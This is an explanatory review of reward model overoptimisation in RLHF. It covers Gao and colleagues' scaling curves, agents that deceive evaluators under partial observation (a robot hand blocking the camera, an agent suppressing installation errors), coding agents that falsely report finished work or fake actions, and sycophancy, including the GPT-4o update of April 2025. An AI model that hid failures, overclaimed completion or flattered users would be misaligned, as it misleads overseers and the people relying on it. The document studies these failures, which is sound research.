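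Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people's opinion of them fell further and further below the reward model's predictions. Eventually, the summaries the model rated higher tended to be the ones people liked less. This experiment measured overoptimisation by using human judges, a method later studies have mostly avoided because it is expensive.

Putting these policies in order requires a measure of how far each one has been trained. Researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a policy's choices differ from those of the policy it started from. For one request, it is

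KL = the sum, over all possible answers, of π(answer) × log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

where π₀ gives the starting policy's probability for an answer and π gives the trained policy's. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. Suppose a model starts out giving two answers equally often. If training shifts it to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37, and if it always gives the first answer, 0.69. A model that always gives an answer it used to give once in a thousand times has a divergence of 6.9.

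Stiennon and colleagues also used this quantity to hold the policy back. They trained on

reward model's score − λ × log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times more likely loses 0.69 from its score. The KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in its own training. It can't tell a harmful change from a useful one, though, since it charges for both at the same rate.

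### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues wanted a formula for this rise and fall, but finding one would have required far more human judgements than they could afford. In place of people, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models, the proxies, to samples of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

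They optimised against the proxy in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, scoring it at 0.23, while the gold model scored it at 0.48. From 100 answers, which gave it more chances to be wrong, the proxy picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole. The gold model scored that at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge", so the gold model is a useful reference but can also be wrong.

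Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score was close to

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

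In this made-up example, α = 1 for both methods, with β = 0.25 for best-of-n and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | −6.26 | 0 |

With these coefficients, best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Reinforcement learning peaks at 7.4 and then declines more slowly. At a divergence of 54.6, the policy is no better than before training. The proxy's score would not reveal this decline, because it generally keeps rising.

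Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted well, but it can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could safely be trained further against them. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The KL penalty was less useful than expected. It stopped the policy from moving as far, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

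The formula also suggests how much continuing feedback could help. Suppose that training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model fitted at the start of each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the same made-up coefficients, reinforcement learning to d = 4 gives a score of 1.23 in a single stage and 4.00 in four stages. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail if the stages are too short.

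No people took part in these measurements, which is their main limitation. The curves show what happens when a proxy is an imperfect copy of its labeller. Any mistakes the labeller makes about what is good would cause a further loss that this experiment cannot detect.

### Length and other easy points

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models overvalue. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to make small edits that improved a summary, and checked whether the reward model preferred the new version. It did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

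Their trained policies wrote longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the advantage the largest model gained from human feedback, so most of the improvement was real. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised policies in other experiments gave very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that correcting for length during training did not cure overoptimisation and might even make it worse. They studied methods that have no separate reward model and instead adjust the language model directly to make the answers people preferred more likely. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such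 as length.

*Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook *RLHF Book*, lists some odder exploits, such as giving confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful and repeating rare words or word fragments that happen to score highly.

### Does the curve still hold for current reward models?

Reward models have become much larger since 2022, and many now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but the basic pattern persists. *Lecture 9* reports that in RLHF runs, the training reward repeatedly keeps climbing after other evaluations have peaked and begun to fall. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, cite a theoretical result that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, notes that researchers have found the same decline in image generators, and that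 one robotic reward model approved attempts in which the robot had used the wrong object.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They fitted proxies to sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain cannot grow faster than this. If every comparison were relevant to every request, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the theoretical limit on the gain by only 37%.

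Their analysis also indicates that the KL divergence worth optimising to grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more. This doesn't give a safe limit for any particular system. The evidence for the exact formula is also weaker than the evidence for slow growth. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies about as well, and the researchers didn't test human labels or a policy that was being trained.

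Reward models that reason were more accurate but not always better to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of model for judging short stories. One reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, and the other only named its choice. Both learned from the labels of a larger gold model, which had been trained on Reddit votes. The judges stayed frozen while the policies kept producing new stories for them to compare.

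At every size, judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than judges that answered without reasoning. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the judge that didn't reason reached a higher peak, as scored by the gold model. The gap averaged 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two games in three. After the peak, policies lost an average of 60 points with judges that didn't reason and 130 with judges that did. In a separate test of one reasoning judge at different points in its training, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

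This is good evidence that accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts how well a reward model will hold up in training. It is weaker evidence against judges that reason. The two kinds of judge had been trained by different methods, and the gold model also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared the biases of the answer-only judges it favoured. When the researchers asked another large model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only side in 42, close to an even split. High gold scores also concealed a serious fault. In one of the winning runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

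Raychev and colleagues' results complicate two of Gao and colleagues' other findings. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes of policy, and both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. With a reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' largest policy peaked at about step 130, the next largest at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but training steps and KL divergence are different measures, so the results don't directly conflict. Raychev and colleagues also got their best results with the weakest restraint they tried on drift from the starting policy. Holding a policy close to its starting point can therefore do more harm than good, at least early in training.

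A reward model that writes a critique of two answers and then picks one can also pick correctly when its critique is flawed, because with only two options it can often guess right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those from one small specialised model. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the main points of a human critique, so they may have marked down some valid points that the person hadn't raised.

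They then trained reward models to match human critiques as well as human verdicts. Four AI judges preferred chatbots trained against the new reward model in 52% of comparisons, and chatbots trained against a verdict-only one in 39%. The chatbots trained against the new model also gave shorter answers, so length doesn't explain their wins.

Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers fitted a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one. The reward model, like an agent, was then training against a learned copy of human judgement. When the researchers froze the second model, its accuracy declined steadily as the critiques changed, but it stayed accurate when they kept updating it with human critiques.

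## What happens when the teacher cannot see everything the agent did?

Fresh labels can correct only the reward model mistakes that the teacher notices. A teacher who watches through one camera, or reads a summary of finished work, judges what seems to have happened. If the teacher cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards both equally.

### The robot hand

The best-known example comes from the project that produced the endless Pong volleys. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the method, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Evaluators compared short clips of its attempts, filmed from a single viewpoint, and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved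 the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Training can produce policies that "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI put it, even if the robot has no intent to deceive and no idea that anyone is watching. A robot that moves at random will sometimes pass its hand in front of the object. An evaluator who compares that clip with one of the hand waving in empty space will reasonably prefer the first. The reward model then gives higher scores to pictures in which the hand covers the object, and the algorithm makes those movements more frequent. A real grasp would score well too, but it requires the right distance and a firm grip, while a hand can block the view from many positions. The reward model may even have copied the evaluators' judgments perfectly, since they did approve of those pictures.

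### Training on what the teacher believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. The agent passes through a series of states, which they treat as the full truth about what happened. The teacher sees only observations, such as camera images or a log file, and several different runs may produce the same observations. The teacher therefore forms a belief about which run took place and judges the observations by their expected value:

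believed return = the sum, over all runs s, of B(s | o) × G(s)

Here o is what the teacher observed, B(s | o) is the probability the teacher assigns to run s after observing o, and G(s) is that run's true return. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1, a hovering hand is worth 0, and a certain picture makes the teacher 90% confident of a grasp. Every run that produces that picture has a believed return of 0.9, including runs where the hand touches nothing.

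Standard RLHF assumes that the teacher compares true returns. If the teacher instead compares the returns it believes the agent earned, the reward model learns those, and training pushes the policy to increase them. Even unlimited comparisons wouldn't change this. Lang and colleagues show that methods without a separate reward model have the same problem.

The teacher can overestimate or underestimate a run's return. The overestimation error is the amount by which the teacher's estimate exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when there is no error in that direction. Lang and colleagues average each error over the runs a policy produces and define two failures by comparing the policy with the best one.

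- Deceptive inflation means that the policy raises both the overestimation error and the believed return. It looks better than it is, and it gains from this.
- Overjustification means that the policy lowers the underestimation error but also lowers the true return. It gives the teacher a more accurate picture at too high a price.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work. If the student spends the whole hour on it, the adviser learns more about what the student did, but the two of them have no time left to plan what comes next.

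Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF misses the best policy for this reason, the policy it selects must show at least one of these failures. The proof rests on a simple identity, which holds for the averages of any policy:

believed return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

The selected policy has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the gap between believed and true return is larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must have gone up, underestimation must have gone down, or both. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation.

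### Hiding a failed installation

In one example, an agent installs software while the teacher reads the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. Success brings the total reward to 11, and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also run the installation with a command that suppresses error messages. A failure then leaves no trace in the log, but the true total is −5 because the teacher would dislike the concealment.

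Suppose the installation works half the time. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there (worth 1) or that it hid a failure (worth −5). If the teacher thinks these are equally likely, the believed return is −2, which is still better than the −4 for a failure the teacher can see.

| Policy | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
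| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. Its believed return is 1.5 too high on average, so this is deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious teacher would prevent it, but only if the teacher were more than 83% sure that a silent log concealed a failure. The general threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra harm the teacher sees in concealment, which is 1 here. If r were 5, the teacher would need to be only more than 50% sure.

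A teacher who suspects hidden failures can also lead RLHF to select the wrong behaviour. Suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the teacher is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping then has a believed return of −4.4, while trying to install CUDA with the errors showing has a true and believed return of −2.5. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because a visible failure shows the teacher that the agent isn't hiding anything.

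### Paying for proof

In another example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can either stop or try to add the NumPy package. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5 more than stopping, and failure is worth 1 less. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A "verbose" setting also records success, but it fills the log with text the teacher doesn't want, which reduces the value of success to 4.

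| Policy | True return | Believed return if the teacher thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Believed return at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't install | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With the distrustful teacher, RLHF selects the verbose installation, which is overjustification. Once trust passes 30%, it selects a policy that does nothing and gets credit for a quiet success. At no level of trust does it select the best policy, which is the quiet installation. To the teacher, a quiet success looks exactly like not trying, and a failure looks worse, so the teacher always believes that not trying has the higher return.

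Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training small simulated agents with a simulated teacher. The results matched the predicted thresholds exactly in the CUDA example and in all but four cases in the NumPy example. This confirms the calculations but doesn't measure how often real teachers hold beliefs that lead to these failures. They also note that a teacher who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be misled. Such a teacher would know how often the agent hides its errors and would take that into account when no error appeared.

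### Are people easier to fool after RLHF?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The evaluators had access to the evidence but too little time to check it all.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid the evaluators more for correct judgements.

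The evaluators didn't train the models. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot comparisons. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests from a much larger set, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. The evaluators judged 250 problems per task, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after RLHF.

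| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. The false-positive rate in the last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares the same set of problems. Reduced effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the increase either, because they used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

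The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. In the question task, the original model sometimes argued for one answer and then shifted to defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In the programming task, the trained model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on tests rather than reading it. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

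Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness, which improved correctness and raised the false-positive rate much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the effect.

### A dispute over the reward

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and disagreed. The training program had cut each story to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. Since the model being trained usually didn't have enough information to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check it, training could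 only make the arguments sound more plausible.

In their full account on ICLR Blogposts, the critics describe repeating the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, used a newer language model and made some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the text that had been missing from the original setup, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the whole story, but the original decline also depended on something else in the old setup.

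According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either. That fairly describes many evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the agent should be unable to read the story. The paper also didn't mention these limits.

The critique also has gaps, since Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human study. For the programming task, they found that the training program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length. This could have encouraged dense code, but they did not test whether it explained the result. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

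The human measurements still show that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. But in the question task, neither the agent nor the grader could see the facts during training, so those measurements are weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is less affected, because the reward in that task came from running the code, though only on two easy tests.

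### Reports of work that nobody watched

Agents that write software may now work for hours, editing files and running commands, and many users read only the final report. The teacher's main observation is then a report that the agent wrote. Lang and colleagues left this out of their model, in which observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions.

Coding agents' reports of their own work are often inaccurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated the success of the task. Much of the surrounding work was genuine. One agent merged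 some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user's request remained unfulfilled.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models review tasks that required reading every file in a collection. All the files would have fitted in the models' working memory. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed at the end that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

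The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew not to rely on them. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones rarely produced the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

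Errors in agents' reports also tend to favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the task. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

Training on incompletely checked reports would be expected to produce this pattern. A grader who reads only the report may prefer a confident claim of completion to an honest account of what is missing. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation, citing both Lang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, but did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. The training tasks may instead have been so easy that the agents always did what they reported. Training would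 then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, even with a grader who saw everything.

### What a better view can fix

The white lines in the robot's scene worked because they made a real grasp look different from a false one. A second camera could have done the same. Extra information helps if it lets the teacher distinguish behaviours they would value differently, so a second camera right beside the first might add very little.

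A judge of written work can also be misled when it can't see everything that matters. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compared two tasks. In the first, a judge read the agent's transcript but couldn't see the measure of success, and it mistook a lack of progress for progress at a rate of 0.44. In the second, the judge could check five requirements in the product itself, such as whether a page had an email field and exactly three steps, and the rate was zero. When the agent judged its own progress on the second task, the rate was 0.50.

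More time helps when the evidence is available but slow to examine. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from people with no time limit. But the researchers didn't vary the evaluators' three-minute limit, so we can't tell from their results how much extra time an evaluator would need. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of automated judges for long computer tasks, notes that experienced reviewers can decide case by case whether an agent succeeded, but that reviewing long runs is expensive.

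Tools can make checking easier by comparing each claim in a report with the record of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built an automated checker that found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample. But the record is also an observation, and it is useful only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions.

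### When different behaviours look identical

If nobody can improve the teacher's view, the learning algorithm could instead treat feedback as a judgement of what the teacher believed had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea. The algorithm would count praise for the robot hand as praise for grasping, because the evaluator thought they saw a grasp, and would not reward the hand for hovering.

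Lang and colleagues tested a version of this in their software examples, using an algorithm that was given the simulated teacher's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen a bad one. In the NumPy example, the algorithm could calculate the value of every event. When the log was silent, the teacher believed there was a 10% chance of success and expected a return of 0.5. Other, unambiguous logs showed that stopping was worth 0, so success had to be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

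In the CUDA example, the teacher's choices don't always reveal the true value of each outcome. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and no other log helps separate the values of those two outcomes, so the teacher's choices depend only on their average. The true values are 11 and 11. If the teacher considers the two outcomes equally likely, values of 1 for an ordinary success and 21 for a success with errors suppressed have the same average and predict the same choices. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress its errors. In one of the four tests, the algorithm chose that policy. In another, the feedback was also ambiguous, and the researchers attribute the good result to luck.

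Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity remains even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the teacher's beliefs. More labels would make the estimate of the average, 11, more precise, but they would not show how to divide it. The algorithm would need another assumption about what the teacher values, or the teacher would need a different observation, such as a log that also recorded the agent's commands.

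## What do chatbots learn when users' approval is the reward?

Chatbot users can usually read the whole answer they are rating, but they can still reward the wrong thing. The main example is sycophancy, which means telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, an agent trained on those ratings learns to agree, even if no evidence is hidden from users and the reward model makes no mistakes. Agreement is often correct because users are often right, but rewarding it becomes a problem when users also approve of answers that agree with their mistakes.

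### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with a small bias. They consider questions in which the user has revealed a false belief, and they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. When training balances reward against a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

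π₀(answer) × e^(reward / λ)

where π₀ is the starting policy. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer earns the same reward and every correction earns Δ less. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(Δ/λ).

If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.2. The table shows how often the trained model would then agree, depending on how often it agreed before training.

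| Penalty strength λ | Agreed 2% of the time | Agreed 20% of the time | Agreed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 23% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 93% | 98% |

With a penalty of 1, a model that starts out evenly split between agreeing and correcting ends up agreeing as often as the raters chose agreement. With a weaker penalty, it agrees much more often than that, because agreeing earns slightly more reward every time. Raters who were almost evenly divided can therefore train a model that hardly ever corrects anyone. A model that rarely agreed with false beliefs before training is less susceptible to this effect, but not immune.

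The reward gap depends on how strongly raters feel as well as on how often they prefer agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreement would be dangerous. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average reward gap is −0.09 because it is calculated from the logarithm of the odds in each pair. Mild training would then make the model correct people more often. Strong training depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeable answers with exceptional scores could reverse this effect.

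To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or objection. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

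People may prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the mistake. The second reason matters most when users rate the answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on independent labelers' ratings, but they have not tested this.

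### Do raters prefer agreement?

According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. The 2023 study helped make human preferences the usual explanation for sycophancy.

Newer measurements show a weaker and less consistent preference for agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. They used a language model to score how much each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

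| Source of the comparisons | Overall margin | Margin on valid factual claims | Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and many of the positive margins came from cases in which the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people generally reward flattery. They add that a model trained on a collection full of valid claims could still learn that agreement is rewarded, even though the raters had good reasons for each choice.

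A small margin doesn't guarantee a small effect, either. Excluding ties, people in the first two collections preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the worked example. Some of those answers were probably better in other ways too, so the 59% figure overstates the effect of agreement itself. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, but the collections differ in too many ways to settle it.

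### Sycophancy that approval didn't cause

Some sycophancy appears before any training on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three small open models at each stage of training. By the end of the imitation stage, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

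This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all of the sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the answers used in the imitation stage, so the small models may have copied sycophancy from them. In all three models, an internal pattern associated with sycophancy was also stronger on average for the answers that the preference data favoured.

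Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. When the question included someone's claim about the answer, even models with no training beyond pretraining shifted towards that answer, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Models presumably learn to defer in this way from text written by people, and doing so is often sensible.

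The researchers also tested whether models would back down in conversation, by objecting to correct answers without offering a reason or an alternative. The three untrained models they could measure mostly kept their answers, while the trained versions gave them up more often, whatever their initial confidence. But this habit had already appeared by the imitation stage, and preference training then weakened it in one model family and strengthened it in another.

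These studies suggest that the effect of rewarding approval depends on the rest of the training. They can't show what happens when a company adds its own users' reactions to the reward, but two companies have published accounts of doing so.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

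In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, named several changes in the update, including new ways to use feedback, changes to the model's memory of its users, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination.

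One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, with 0.74 against 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.68. Once the weight passes one third, further training pushes the model towards flattery. Two changes that would each be too small to cross that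 threshold alone could cross it together.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to these users than to the testers and released the update.

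The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had become part of the reward. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks will do well on a test that counts them. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they didn't depend on those clicks.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle changes. Its first account also described plans to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several personalities.

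Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell from this case how much that signal contributed. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with heart reactions isolates the effect of approval better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to the predicted probability of a heart. They compared the versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

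| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the heaviest weight sometimes said an affectionate goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. When one user kept typing gibberish, it wished them well and said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

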